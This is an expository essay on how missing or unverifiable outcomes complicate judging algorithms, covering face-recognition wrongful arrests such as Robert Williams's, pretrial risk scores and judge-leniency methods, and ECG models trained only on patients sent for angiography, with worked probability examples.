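A face search gives police a possible name for a stranger in a picture. The name is right or wrong whatever the police do next, which makes it easier to check than overdiagnosis. If a camera filmed a thief in a shop, fingerprints, DNA, phone records or an alibi can often show whether the man whose name came up was there. Robbins argues that a face match needs no explanation from the software, because someone can look at the face or check the person's ID.

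At an airport gate, an officer can check a match by comparing the traveller's face with the passport photograph. In a criminal investigation, an ID shows the suspect's name but not whether the suspect is the person in the image police searched with. The suspect's resemblance to that person is also weak evidence, because the software picked the suspect for that resemblance.

### How a search produces a name

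Police give the software a *probe image*, often a still from a security camera. The software converts the face into a numerical code and compares it with the codes of photographs in a *gallery*, such as mugshots and driver's licence photos. It then returns the closest candidates, usually with a similarity score for each. *Expert Report of Dr. Michael C King* (2024), written for a Detroit lawsuit, stresses that nobody should expect this process to yield a positive identification.

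Florida's face recognition gallery holds about 15 million mugshots and 25 million licence photos, according to Biometric Update's *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*. If the software wrongly matched only one in a million pairs of strangers, a search of those 40 million photos would still produce about 40 false matches, all of them people who look like the culprit. If the culprit's photo is not in the gallery, every candidate the search returns is wrong.

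A similarity score measures how alike two faces look, and two strangers can look very alike, so a score of 93% does not mean a 93% chance that the photographs show the same person. Biometric Update's *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training* reports that a former guard at a casino in Reno, Nevada, described up to a dozen false alerts a day with scores of 100%. The casino's security director put the share of false alerts at around 10%, while the guard put it at closer to half.

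### The arrest of Robert Williams

In October 2018, someone stole watches from a Shinola shop in Detroit. The *First Amended Complaint* (2023), filed by the American Civil Liberties Union and others for Robert Williams, gives his side's account of what followed. The city later settled without admitting liability.

1. **Image.** The shop's camera had filmed a man in a hat, in poor light, who never looked at the lens. The shop's security consultant gave the footage and some stills to the police.
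2. **Search.** Detroit police sent a still to the Michigan State Police, whose search returned an expired driver's licence photo of Williams as a possible match, according to ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*. It did not return his current licence photo.
3. **Line-up.** A detective put the current photo on a sheet with five others. He arranged for the security consultant to view it, although she had not been in the shop that day and had only watched the same video. Police had told her that their lead came from face recognition, and she had a still from the video in front of her. She picked Williams.
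4. **Warrant.** The detective asked a magistrate for an arrest warrant. He mentioned the face match but not that the consultant had never seen the thief in person. He also left out a licence plate that police had linked to the suspected thief, and that nothing connected to Williams.
5. **Arrest.** On January 9, 2020, officers arrested Williams on his front lawn, in front of his wife and two young daughters. In the interview room they showed him two stills from the video and his licence photo, as WITF's *The computer got it wrong* (2020) recounts.
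6. **Release.** He spent about 30 hours in jail before police released him with the charge still pending. Prosecutors later dropped the case and apologized, according to PBS's *Detroit police challenged over face recognition flaws*.

At the time of the theft, Williams was driving home from work outside Detroit. The police had 15 months to find this out before they arrested him.

### Why the line-up added so little

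Bayes' rule shows how much a confirmation is worth. It is easiest to use with odds, the chance that the match is right divided by the chance that it is wrong:

odds after the check = odds before × P(check confirms | match right) / P(check confirms | match wrong).

Suppose a match is 50% likely to be right, which is odds of 1 to 1, and an independent check confirms 90% of right matches and 9% of wrong ones. A confirmation is then ten times as likely if the match is right as if it is wrong, so it raises the odds to 10 to 1, a probability of about 91%.

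Now suppose police use a line-up instead. The witness picks the suspect 90% of the time if he is the culprit, but also 60% of the time if he isn't, because the software selected him for looking like the culprit and the other five people in the line-up resemble the culprit less. The ratio of these two rates is only 1.5, so the chance that the match is right rises to 60%. In a fair line-up, where an innocent suspect resembles the culprit no more than the others do, a witness who guessed would pick him only one time in six.

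The starting figure of 50% may be generous. James Craig, then Detroit's police chief, estimated that the technology, used by itself, would misidentify people 96% of the time.

| Chance the match is right before the check | After an independent confirmation (ratio 10) | After a line-up with a lookalike (ratio 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91% | 60% |
| 4% | 29% | 6% |

The Detroit line-up failed as an independent check in two ways. The consultant knew about the face match, which might have influenced her choice. She was also comparing the same poor image with the same man's face, so the resemblance would have remained even if police had not told her about the match. A pathologist who examines a mole's tissue, by contrast, has evidence that was not in the photograph.

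Wessler (2024), in *Police Say a Simple Warning Will Prevent Face Recognition Wrongful Arrests*, argues that the extra steps police take can make an unreliable match worse. In the example, the line-up makes the match slightly more likely to be right, but a detective or magistrate may wrongly treat 60% as if it were 91%.

A second witness helps less than a second independent check would. Biometric Update's *Florida man's facial recognition match not probable cause for wrongful arrest* reports that after a face search in an attempted child abduction case, police in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, showed a photo of Robert Dillon to two witnesses, and both picked him. If the match had a 50% probability of being correct, two independent confirmations with a likelihood ratio of 10 each would raise that to 99%. Two line-ups with a ratio of 1.5 each would raise it to 69% at most, and probably less,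 because if one witness mistakes a face for the culprit's, another is likely to do the same.

The police also had evidence against the match. Automatic licence plate readers had not detected Dillon's vehicles in Jacksonville Beach around the time of the crime, according to Reason's *ACLU Sues After Facial Recognition Falsely Identifies Florida Man* (2026). If the readers had a 60% chance of detecting his car when he was there, the lack of a detection lowers the probability that he was the culprit from 50% to 29%. Adding the evidence of both witnesses raises it only to 47%.

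### The documented arrests

Counts of wrongful arrests differ. A *Washington Post* investigation in January 2025, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, found at least eight in the United States. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* gives at least nine as of March 2026. Yu and Wessler's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests* lists 14 people, and the ACLU's count was at least 15 by June 2026.

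Four people not on Yu and Wessler's list appear in other reports: Jason Vernau in Miami, Alain Vizcay Osorio in a Kentucky case, and two men arrested by the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office. They bring the total to at least 18 wrongful arrests after a face search.

Yu and Wessler say that a tainted line-up contributed to the arrest in at least seven of the cases they know of. In others, the only confirmation was an officer's own comparison of the photographs, which has the same weakness. The table shows some of the evidence police could have used instead. It draws on Yu and Wessler, Reason, Diario Judicial's *Que el algoritmo no te mande en cana* and Wendela's *Tennessee Grandmother's $10M Lawsuit Exposes the Risks of AI Policing*. Much of the information in it comes from the arrested people's lawyers.

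| Arrest | Evidence that could have cleared the person |
|---|---|
| Nijeer Parks, New Jersey, 2019 | DNA and fingerprint results that police did not wait for |
| Kimberlee Williams, Oklahoma, 2021, for bank fraud in Maryland | Social media posts tagged with locations in Oklahoma |
| Robert Dillon, Florida, 2024 | The culprit's food order and payment records; Dillon's phone location; proof that he was at work that day |
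| Alain Vizcay Osorio, Florida, 2025, for cheque fraud in Kentucky | Proof that he was at work in Nebraska |
| Trevis Williams, New York, 2025 | His build: he was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the suspect |
| Angela Lipps, Tennessee, 2025, for bank theft in North Dakota | Bank records that placed her in Tennessee |

Kimberlee Williams and Lipps each spent about six months in custody. Lipps is suing the city of Fargo, which denies that its detective failed to investigate further after the match. Biometric Update's *Police deny legal wrongdoing in arrest prompted by false facial recognition match* adds that the city had no written policy on face recognition.

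One arrest tests Robbins's suggestion about ID. In September 2023, the Reno casino's system matched Jason Killinger to a man whom the casino had banned for falling asleep there. Killinger was carrying a valid Nevada driver's licence in another name. According to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*, the officer phoned a sergeant about the conflict, and the sergeant told him to arrest Killinger so that fingerprints could confirm his identity. The officer suspected that someone at the state's licensing department had conspired with Killinger. The ID was a good check here because the question was whether Killinger was a particular named man. It correctly identified him before the arrest, but the officer trusted the software instead.

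Even a correct face match can lead to the wrong person. One of the two Jacksonville men, a supermarket manager, was the man in the photographs police used in their search. A sex offender had copied them from the manager's Facebook page and sent them to an undercover officer. Looking at the manager's face would only have confirmed the match, but records of who controlled the account that sent the photographs might have exposed the mistake.

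### The case for using it as a lead

Police departments generally defend face recognition as a source of leads, not proof. Jacksonville's sheriff said that if anyone offered a match alone as *probable cause*, the legal standard for an arrest, he would probably throw them out of his office. A lead that is usually wrong is a poor reason to arrest someone, but it can still justify a few phone calls. If Craig's estimate is right, a name from a search has a 4% chance of being correct, compared with one in a million for a name picked at random from a gallery of a million people.

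A lead can also produce evidence that doesn't depend on resemblance. After a murder in Cleveland in 2024, police used Clearview AI's face recognition software on footage of a man whose build, clothing and walk resembled the killer's. They got a search warrant for a suspect's home and found a gun. A judge excluded the evidence because he considered the match no better than an anonymous tip and the police had not told the court they had used face recognition. Prosecutors appealed, according to Biometric Update's *Judge throws out Clearview facial recognition match in US murder case*.

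The software has improved in official tests. A 2019 study by the US standards agency, NIST, found that false matches were up to 100 times more common for people from some countries than from others. Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* reports that the top-ranked algorithms show very small differences between groups in NIST's latest tests. But the 2019 study used only high-quality photographs, according to the Williams complaint, and good results on such photographs are weak evidence that the software can identify a thief in a hat filmed in bad light.

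Supporters can also point out that known wrongful arrests are few compared with police searches, which had reached 2 million by June 2024 with Clearview alone. This comparison does not give an error rate, because most searches do not end in an arrest and some mistakes never come to light. Police in the Maryland and Cleveland cases did not tell the courts about the face search. An ACLU lawyer quoted in ABC News' *Detroit paying $300,000 to man wrongly accused of theft* said that people charged after a match and a line-up often face strong pressure to plead guilty. If an innocent person pleads guilty, the conviction makes the match look correct.

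### Rules that require independent evidence

Detroit's settlement with Williams in June 2024 included new rules, which a federal court can enforce for four years. Under the *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal With Prejudice* (US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, 2024), detectives may request a face search only when investigating serious violent crimes or home invasions. They may not make an arrest or ask for a warrant based only on a match and a line-up. They also need independent, reliable evidence, such as phone data or DNA.

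The agreement also requires detectives to have an independent and reliable reason to suspect a person before putting them in a line-up. The witness must have seen the crime, the officer running the line-up must not know which photo shows the suspect, and nobody may tell the witness that police used face recognition. The last two rules keep the software's output from influencing the witness. The requirement for independent evidence is still needed because the software selects people who look like the culprit, so a witness who knows nothing about the search may pick an innocent person because of the same resemblance.

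Two examiners and a supervisor must also approve each lead. They may catch a careless match, but all three compare the same two faces, so a close lookalike could get past them. Warrant requests must include a report listing any flaws in the probe image. The city also agreed to audit arrests that followed face searches from 2017 to 2023 and to notify prosecutors of any that lacked independent evidence. Detroit's searches have fallen by 91% since 2023, according to OECD's *Detroit Police Facial Recognition Misidentifications Lead to Lawsuits and Policy Changes* (2026).

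Indiana has enacted a similar protection. Maryland's 2024 law requires additional, independently obtained evidence, and the ACLU of Maryland has urged the state police to specify that a line-up doesn't count as such evidence.

A department's policy may not prevent arrests based on face recognition alone. When a detective in Florence, Kentucky, sought the warrant for Osorio, police policy already required further investigation before face recognition could establish probable cause. In November 2026, a federal judge refused to dismiss Osorio's lawsuit against the detective, ruling that the Constitution forbids arrests based only on an uncorroborated AI conclusion. The detective denies wrongdoing. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that the judge also denied him, at this stage, the immunity that often protects officials from such suits.

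## Release before trial: outcomes seen only for those set free

Soon after an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant goes home or stays in jail until the trial. Many judges first see a risk score, which estimates how likely the defendant is to miss a court date or face a new arrest, usually based on age and criminal record. Police can look for other evidence to check a face match because it concerns something that has already happened, but a risk score concerns what a defendant might do if released. A defendant in jail cannot miss court and has little chance to commit a crime such as burglary. Court records therefore show these outcomes only for released defendants, a problem known as selective labels.

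*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* explains that a judge may set bail, which the defendant then either pays or stays in jail. Whether an outcome is recorded can therefore depend on the defendant's savings as well as on the judge's view of the risk. Researchers often simplify this process to release or detention.

### Accuracy among released defendants

Suppose the court files of 200 young men show the same age, charge and criminal record. At their hearings, the judge notices that half have a relative in the room who promises to bring them back to court. The judge releases those 100 and detains the rest. Ten of those released miss court.

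A model trained on the court's records will give everyone of this description a 10% risk, and a test on the released men will confirm that figure. But suppose 40% of the 100 detained men would have missed court if released. The true rate for all 200 is then 25%, and if the court trusted the model and released everyone, 50 men would miss court instead of 10. The court can't detect this error from its records because nobody wrote down whether a relative came.

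The difficulty remains when the missing outcomes are filled in by a rule. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) compared several such rules and found that the choice substantially changed the resulting models' predictions. One rule kept the original records, which count a detained person as someone who did not miss court. A model that predicts a missed date for that person is then marked wrong, even if the judge ordered detention because they expected the same thing. This rule produced the best scores on the detained cases and the worst on cases with a real outcome. The scores on the detained cases are little evidence of accuracy, because the model was reproducing labels that detention had created.

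### Contraction: comparing lenient and strict judges

Judges in the same court often disagree about whom to release, and this supplies some of the missing outcomes. If the court assigns cases to judges at random, a lenient judge will release some people whom a stricter colleague would have detained, and the court will see what they do. *The Selective Labels Problem* built a method on this, called *contraction* because it shrinks the lenient judge's pool of released defendants.

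Here is how it works for two judges with 1,000 cases each:

1. Start with the most lenient judge. Judge A released 900 defendants, and 180 of them missed court.
2. Choose a stricter judge for comparison. Judge B released 700 defendants, and 126 of them missed court.
3. Use the algorithm to rank Judge A's 900 released defendants by risk, and remove the 200 with the highest scores. That leaves 700, the same number as Judge B released.
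4. Look up how many of the remaining 700 missed court. If 70 of the 200 removed defendants had missed court, the answer is 110.

| | Released | Missed court | Missed court, as a share of all 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 900 | 180 | 18.0% |
| Judge B | 700 | 126 | 12.6% |
| Judge A, with the algorithm detaining 200 more | 700 | 110 | 11.0% |

Judge B detained 200 more people than Judge A, which avoided about 54 missed court dates. The algorithm would have avoided 70 with the same number of extra detentions. Detaining 200 of Judge A's released defendants at random would have avoided about 40, so Judge B had some skill at spotting risk. These comparisons don't require guessing what a jailed person would have done.

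But with only 1,000 cases per judge, chance could easily produce the gap between 12.6% and 11.0%. The same gap would be convincing with around 10,000 cases per judge.

The comparison also fails if the two judges see different kinds of defendants. If Judge B sits on the nights when police bring in more serious cases, a higher failure rate is weak evidence about Judge B's judgement. Even assignment that looks random may not be enough. *A Sharp Test for the Judge Leniency Design* (2024) examined records from Philadelphia, where other research had used differences between bail magistrates to estimate how detention affects convictions. The assumptions behind that approach failed the test for three of four types of offence, but passed when the researchers pooled all the cases. Those assumptions are stronger than the ones contraction needs, and usually include that a strict magistrate detains everyone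 a lenient one would. A failed test therefore does not prove that the assignment was unfair, but it is a reason to check each type of case separately.

Contraction also requires judges to differ in leniency, and it can only test release rates up to that of the most lenient judge. If no judge releases more than 90% of defendants, it cannot test an algorithm that would release 95%. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) notes that the method draws on cases where decision-makers disagree, so it cannot evaluate decisions about a kind of defendant whom every judge detains. The paper proposes treating consistent agreement among experts as a sign that they are right, and filling in the missing outcomes accordingly. That may be reasonable for a defendant who has fled three times before, but using it to test the judges is circular because it assumes they are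 accurate wherever they agree.

A less obvious problem is that contraction leaves Judge A's own 100 detentions in place, so the 11.0% is the result of Judge A and the algorithm working in sequence. Suppose that the algorithm, working alone, would have released 60 of those 100 people and detained 260 of the 900 whom Judge A released. It would still release 700 in total. If 94 of the 640 people whom both would release missed court, the algorithm's total would be between 94 and 154, depending on the 60 people with no recorded outcome. That is 9.4% to 15.4% of all cases. Judge B's 12.6% falls within that range, so we cannot tell from the records whether the algorithm or Judge B is better, just as we could not judge the bank's new algorithm from its files.

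### The New York simulation

The best-known use of this approach is *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), in which Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues studied about 758,000 release decisions in New York City. They trained a model to predict missed court dates from each defendant's age, current charge and criminal record. Judges had released nearly half of the defendants the model ranked in the riskiest 1%, and more than half of those released missed court.

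The researchers then compared strict judges with lenient ones. The stricter judges picked their extra detainees from across the model's risk ranking, rather than detaining the next riskiest people on it. The researchers calculated that choosing the extra detainees by predicted risk would have prevented as many missed court dates with about half as many extra detentions.

The most widely quoted figures come from a more ambitious simulation, in which the algorithm made every decision in the city. Missed court dates fell by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or the jail population fell by up to 41.9% with no rise in missed dates. Contraction alone cannot produce these figures, because the algorithm would release some people whom the judges had jailed. The researchers had to estimate those people's behaviour from that of released defendants who looked similar in the data.

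The researchers recognized that judges might know, for instance, which teenagers belong to a gang, and release only those who don't. That would make the algorithm look better than it is. The researchers checked how the results changed if jailed defendants were riskier than they appeared. They also compared lenient and strict judges, and this evidence did not depend on how risky the jailed defendants were. The comparison is therefore the firmer result, although it is less striking than the simulation of the whole city.

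Critics have also questioned the outcome being measured. Rearrest is only a proxy for crime, since police make more arrests where they patrol more, and some people commit crimes without getting caught. Kleinberg and colleagues mainly used missed court dates, which the courts themselves record, and found that the simulated gains extended to other outcomes, including violent crime. This is a fair reply, but missed dates are an imperfect measure too, because a defendant who couldn't get time off work counts the same as one who fled the state.

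Another objection is that judges may have aims the model leaves out. A judge might release a riskier defendant who would otherwise lose a job or leave children without a parent. Kleinberg and colleagues replied that New York law told judges to consider only the risk of flight. Judges may not have followed that rule, however. Kleinberg and colleagues also replied that the algorithm could achieve its gains while reducing racial disparities in jail.

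The economist Ashesh Rambachan later took the objection more seriously by looking for decisions that a judge with accurate beliefs about risk would not make under any of a wide range of priorities. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* reports that he analyzed 758,027 New York decisions and found that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. The article also says that an algorithm would be 20% more accurate, but this does not follow, because the 20% is the share of judges who make these mistakes. Rambachan stresses that replacing judges would not necessarily be an improvement, since that depends on what the justice system is trying to achieve.

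### Ranges that use more than one judge

The records of Judges A and B can also help estimate what share of defendants would miss court if the court released everyone. Pooling the records and assuming nothing about the 400 people the judges detained gives a worst-case range of 15.3% to 35.3%. Each further assumption narrows this range.

| Assumption | Share of all defendants who would miss court |
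|---|---|
| None | 15.3% to 35.3% |
| Chance decided which judge heard each case | 18% to 28% |
| Also, the failure rate follows a straight line as judges release more people | 21% |
| Instead of the straight line, the defendants on whom judges differ are as risky as the average defendant | 27% |

Random assignment halves the range. Because both judges saw the same mix of people, the range for either judge's cases must contain the rate for everyone. That range is 18% to 28% for Judge A, the lenient judge, and 12.6% to 42.6% for Judge B, the strict one. Judge A's range lies inside Judge B's, so Judge B's cases don't narrow it further.

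The failure rate among released defendants was 18% for Judge B, who released 70%, and 20% for Judge A, who released 90%. Extending a straight line through these two points gives a rate of 21% for a judge who releases everyone. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, used this kind of extrapolation across many New York City judges to estimate the average risk of white and Black defendants. They attributed two-thirds of the gap in release rates to unequal treatment of defendants with the same potential for misconduct. Shorter extrapolations are more trustworthy, and a court with several judges who release 95% of defendants needs a shorter one than Judge A's court does.

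The 27% comes from a formula analysed by Chen, Li and Mao (2025), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*. With two judges, it divides the difference in missed court dates by the difference in release rates:

(0.180 − 0.126) / (0.90 − 0.70) = 0.27.

This is the failure rate of the extra people whom Judge A released. It applies to everyone only if whatever the judges noticed but did not record, and that led them to different decisions, had nothing to do with risk. Chen and colleagues call the conditions for an exact answer overly strong, and the example shows why. If 27% of all 1,000 defendants would miss court, then 90 of the 100 people Judge A detained would have done so. If the rate is 21%, then 30 of the 100 would have. The records fit both rates, which is a good reason to also report the range of 18% to 28%. Chen and colleagues derive the tightest possible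 ranges for this situation and use them to train and test models.

Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy developed a more flexible approach. According to *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026), it bounds an algorithm's performance under alternative restrictions on how cases were selected. One such restriction limits how much riskier detained people can be than released people with the same recorded traits, similar to the cap on refused borrowers' risk in the loan example.

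This helps with the 60 people whom the algorithm would have released and Judge A detained. If similar defendants who were released missed court 25% of the time, and the 60 would have missed it at least as often but no more than twice as often, then between 15 and 30 of them would have missed court. The algorithm's failure rate would then be between 10.9% and 12.4%, below Judge B's 12.6%. The algorithm would do worse than Judge B only if the 60 were more than 2.1 times as likely to miss court as the similar defendants who were released. It is still an open question whether Judge A's impressions at a hearing could reveal a difference that large.

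Regulators often ask whether a different algorithm could be more accurate without being less fair, and Liu and colleagues address this question. They measure accuracy by the share of wrong decisions within each of two groups, and fairness by whether the groups receive each decision equally often. The fairness measure depends only on the decisions, so missing outcomes affect only the accuracy measure. The *frontier* is the set of algorithms for which improving one of these measures would make another worse.

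The method sometimes gives a definite answer without any assumption about the missing outcomes. Suppose judges released 90% of one set of defendants, and 10% of those released missed court. If everyone in the set had been released, between 9% and 19% would have missed court. In a second set of the same size and from the same group, judges released 80%, and 40% of those missed court, which gives a range of 32% to 52%. Because the ranges don't overlap, an algorithm that detains the first set and releases the second would make fewer errors by doing the reverse, whatever the jailed defendants would have done, and it would detain the same number of people. Liu and colleagues show how to construct such an improvement for both groups at once when the data rule out that the existing algorithm is on the frontier.

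Locating the frontier exactly requires the missing-at-random assumption, which would fail in the case of the young men with relatives in court. The October 2026 draft describes applications to real data as still in preparation, so it isn't yet known how wide the ranges are in practice.

### Trials of risk scores

Simulations also don't show how judges respond to an algorithm in practice. Researchers led by the statistician Kosuke Imai and the law professor James Greiner tested this in Dane County, Wisconsin. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, calls their study the first field trial of its kind.

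The algorithm was the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which dozens of American jurisdictions use. It is much simpler than the New York model, with only nine inputs: the defendant's age and eight about criminal history. It produces scores for the risk of missing court, committing any new offence and committing a violent one. Local rules then convert the scores into a recommendation. In Dane County, the main choice was between cash bail and a *signature bond*, which releases the defendant without a deposit.

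The researchers decided at random whether the judge saw the PSA in each case. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses 1,891 first arrests from the trial's interim data. It counts a decision as wrong if the judge imposed cash bail on someone who would have stayed out of trouble without it, or gave a signature bond to someone who then got into trouble. The first kind of error cannot be identified from the records, because they don't include what someone given cash bail would have done without it.

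Random assignment gets round this. As with undiagnosed cancers in the Swedish screening trial, the number of people per thousand who would behave well on a signature bond should be about the same in both groups. If judges with the PSA give signature bonds to 620 of these people and judges without it to 600, the first group must contain 20 fewer people with unnecessary cash bail. In general,

change in unnecessary bail = −(change in signature bonds that turn out well).

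The trial can therefore measure whether the PSA changes the judge's error rate without measuring the error rate itself. This assumes that the PSA affects defendants only through the bail decision. A judge who told a defendant about a high score might frighten them into turning up for court, which would make the calculation wrong.

Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant improvement in the judge's decisions for any of the three outcomes. The judge agreed with the recommendation in about 76% of cases after seeing it, compared with 70% without seeing it. But the share of defendants who received a signature bond barely changed, at 74% with the PSA and 75% without. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), an earlier analysis of the trial, suggests one reason. The judge tended to make harsher decisions for defendants with higher PSA scores even without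 seeing the scores, presumably because the judge could already see much of the same criminal history.

No defendants in the trial had their bail set by the PSA alone, so Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated ranges for the error rates that following it would have produced. The missing outcomes matter only for defendants who got cash bail from the judge but would have got a signature bond under the PSA. They made up 70 of the 948 defendants (7.4%) in the group where the judge saw the PSA. The range for each kind of error is therefore at most about 7 percentage points wide, and the range for all errors together at most about 15, before using other information about the defendants to narrow the ranges.

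Those ranges were narrow enough to show that following the PSA would have produced substantially more unnecessary bail than the judge's decisions did, and more errors overall when the outcome was a new violent offence. Following the PSA would have meant cash bail for about 36% of defendants, while the judge imposed it on about 25%. A language model available at the time also did worse than the judge.

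"Worse" here depends heavily on how one weighs the two errors. The headline comparison counts an unnecessary bail demand and a missed violent offence as equally bad. Only 5% of defendants in the trial committed a new violent offence, so under equal weighting, never imposing cash bail would score better than the judge's decisions unless more than half of the people the judge gave cash bail would otherwise have committed one. Few people would accept equal weighting as a guide to bail policy. The method allows other weights, and a court more concerned about violence than unnecessary bail would want to see the results under them.

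*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports data on 9,855 first arrests from a newer and larger trial in four Utah counties, which again randomized whether the judge saw the PSA. The PSA was harsher than the judge in Wisconsin but more lenient in Utah, where it recommended release without cash bail for about 65% of defendants, while judges without the PSA granted it to only 18%.

The published counts and rearrest rates are enough to apply the Wisconsin calculation to Utah:

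| Per 1,000 defendants | Judge without PSA | Judge with PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Released without cash bail | 183 | 236 |
| Of these, had a new arrest or citation within two years | 22 | 30 |
| Of these, had none | 161 | 206 |

Judges who saw the PSA released 53 more people per thousand without cash bail. Releases with no new offence rose by 45 per thousand, so unnecessary cash bail fell by the same amount, while releases followed by a new offence rose by 8 per thousand. That rise does not necessarily mean more crime, because many people who had to post cash bail also offended within two years. Among all defendants, with or without cash bail, about 16% had a new arrest or citation when the judge did not see the PSA and 17% when the judge did, a difference that chance could easily produce.

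These are raw comparisons, without the adjustments that Imai and colleagues use in their analysis, and they assume that judges given the PSA did not also change conditions such as monitoring. Even so, the result is more encouraging than Wisconsin's, probably because a lenient recommendation can change more decisions in a court where judges set cash bail for nearly everyone.

Utah also offers an unusual way around the problem of judges knowing things they don't write down, because there is no hearing at this stage. The judge decides from a file containing the charges, a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, any criminal record the judge looks up and, in half the cases, the PSA. The researchers obtained the same material and used a language model to turn the officers' accounts into data they could adjust for. If two defendants' files are alike and only one got cash bail, the researchers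 can treat the difference as chance. That assumption would be hard to defend if the judge had held a hearing and seen, for example, which relatives came. It is plausible here but not certain, and Ulichney and Coston (2026) note in *Beyond the Training Distribution* that data cannot directly test an assumption of this kind.

This lets Imai and colleagues study whether bail does any good, which neither contraction nor the Wisconsin method covers. A conventional risk score predicts what a defendant will do if released without bail, so it gives the same number to someone whom bail would stop from reoffending and to someone who would reoffend either way. Bail might even make some people more likely to offend. Each defendant shows only one outcome, so no one can tell from the files who belongs to which type. A court could still use averages to compare policies by their expected value, if it values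 a decision as the sum of one value for what happened and another for what would have happened otherwise. The calculation could include a penalty for jailing people who would have done no harm, but the court would have to choose the size of that penalty.

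## Heart attack testing: models that learn only from patients doctors chose to test

A hospital can find out whether a patient has a blocked coronary artery, the usual cause of a heart attack. The artery is blocked or open whether or not a doctor checks, just as a mole is cancerous or harmless whether or not anyone biopsies it. A court has no similar way to find out what a jailed defendant would have done if released.

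The definitive test is coronary angiography. A cardiologist threads a thin tube into the arteries that feed the heart (cardiac catheterization), injects dye and takes X-rays that show any blockage. The cardiologist can often open a blocked artery during the same procedure with a stent, a small metal tube. But catheterization can damage the kidneys or cause a stroke, and in the United States it costs tens of thousands of dollars, so doctors reserve it for patients they already suspect have a blockage.

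Doctors base that suspicion on symptoms and two cheap tests. An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity, and a blood test detects troponin, a protein that dying heart muscle releases. Neither test can show a blockage directly. Software that reads ECGs could help doctors choose whom to send for angiography, but developers can train it on angiography results only from patients whom doctors sent.

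### Models that ranked untested patients backwards

In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Alexander Schubert, Anton Håkansson and Ziad Obermeyer examined what happens when such software is used on everyone else. They used public records from the emergency department of an American teaching hospital. The patient had catheterization within 10 days in 2,437 visits. In 65,854 others, the patient had neither that nor a stress test, which looks for signs of a blockage while the heart is working hard.

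The researchers trained three existing ECG models on the catheterized patients to predict who would receive a stent or bypass surgery. The models predicted this fairly well, with AUROCs from 0.740 to 0.770. The untested patients had no angiography results, so the researchers looked instead at who had a major cardiac event, such as heart muscle damage or death, within 30 days. The AUROCs for these patients were 0.381 to 0.478, which means that those who had an event tended to have lower scores than those who didn't.

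A second experiment used traces from 18,909 patients in Chongqing, China, all of whom had angiography. Their records distinguish several conditions that doctors group together as *acute coronary syndrome*, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart:

- An *occlusion* heart attack, in which an artery is completely or almost completely blocked, often changes the trace in recognizable ways.
- A *STEMI* is a heart attack that doctors define by a particular change in the trace, a raised ST segment.
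- An *NSTEMI* is a heart attack without that change. The trace may be abnormal in other ways, or normal.
- *Unstable angina* is a shortage of blood that has not killed enough muscle to raise troponin. The trace is often normal.

The researchers trained a separate model on each condition and one on all acute coronary syndromes together, then applied them to the American patients. The table shows how well each model's scores predicted cardiac events within 30 days.

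| Condition the model learned to recognize | AUROC, catheterized patients | AUROC, untested patients |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion heart attack | 0.633 | 0.709 |
| STEMI | 0.633 | 0.693 |
| NSTEMI | 0.613 | 0.680 |
| Any acute coronary syndrome | 0.573 | 0.517 |
| Unstable angina | 0.402 | 0.310 |

Among untested patients, the event rate rose from 2.7% in the tenth with the lowest occlusion scores to 30.5% in the tenth with the highest. For the unstable angina model, the rate fell from 34.3% in the lowest-scoring tenth to 5.7% in the highest. For the model of all syndromes, the rate was higher at both ends of the scale than in the middle, which is why its AUROC was close to that of guessing.

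### How a healthy trace becomes a warning sign

A model trained only on tested patients' traces and results will miss disease that doesn't show on the trace, and it will also rank patients backwards. Doctors test people with normal traces when something else is alarming, such as severe pain or a high troponin level, so the patients with normal traces who reach angiography are unusually likely to have a blockage. The model therefore learns that a normal trace goes with disease.

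The researchers simulated this. In the simulation, some patients have disease that doesn't show on the trace, and this hidden disease is equally common whatever the trace looks like. An alarming sign that the model isn't given appears in 90% of patients with hidden disease and 10% of the others. Doctors test 90% of patients with the sign. When the sign is absent, they decide by the trace, testing 5% of patients with the healthiest trace and 90% of those with the worst.

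Suppose 5% of patients have invisible disease. At the healthiest trace, the chance that doctors test a patient who has it is

*a* = (0.90 × 0.90) + (0.10 × 0.05) = 0.815,

and the chance that they test a patient who doesn't is

*b* = (0.10 × 0.90) + (0.90 × 0.05) = 0.135.

Bayes' rule multiplies the original odds of invisible disease by the ratio of these two chances:

odds among the tested = (0.05/0.95) × (*a*/*b*) = (0.05/0.95) × (0.815/0.135) = 0.32.

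Odds of 0.32 are a probability of about 24%. For untested patients, the ratio uses the chances of not having the test:

odds among the untested = (0.05/0.95) × (1 − *a*)/(1 − *b*) = (0.05/0.95) × (0.185/0.865) = 0.011,

which is about 1%. At the worst trace, doctors test 90% of patients with or without the sign. Testing therefore reveals nothing about invisible disease, and the share stays at 5% in both groups.

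| Per 1,000 patients with each trace | Healthiest trace | Worst trace |
|---|---|---|
| Tested | 169 | 900 |
| Of these, have invisible disease | 41 (24%) | 45 (5%) |
| Untested | 831 | 100 |
| Of these, have invisible disease | 9 (1%) | 5 (5%) |

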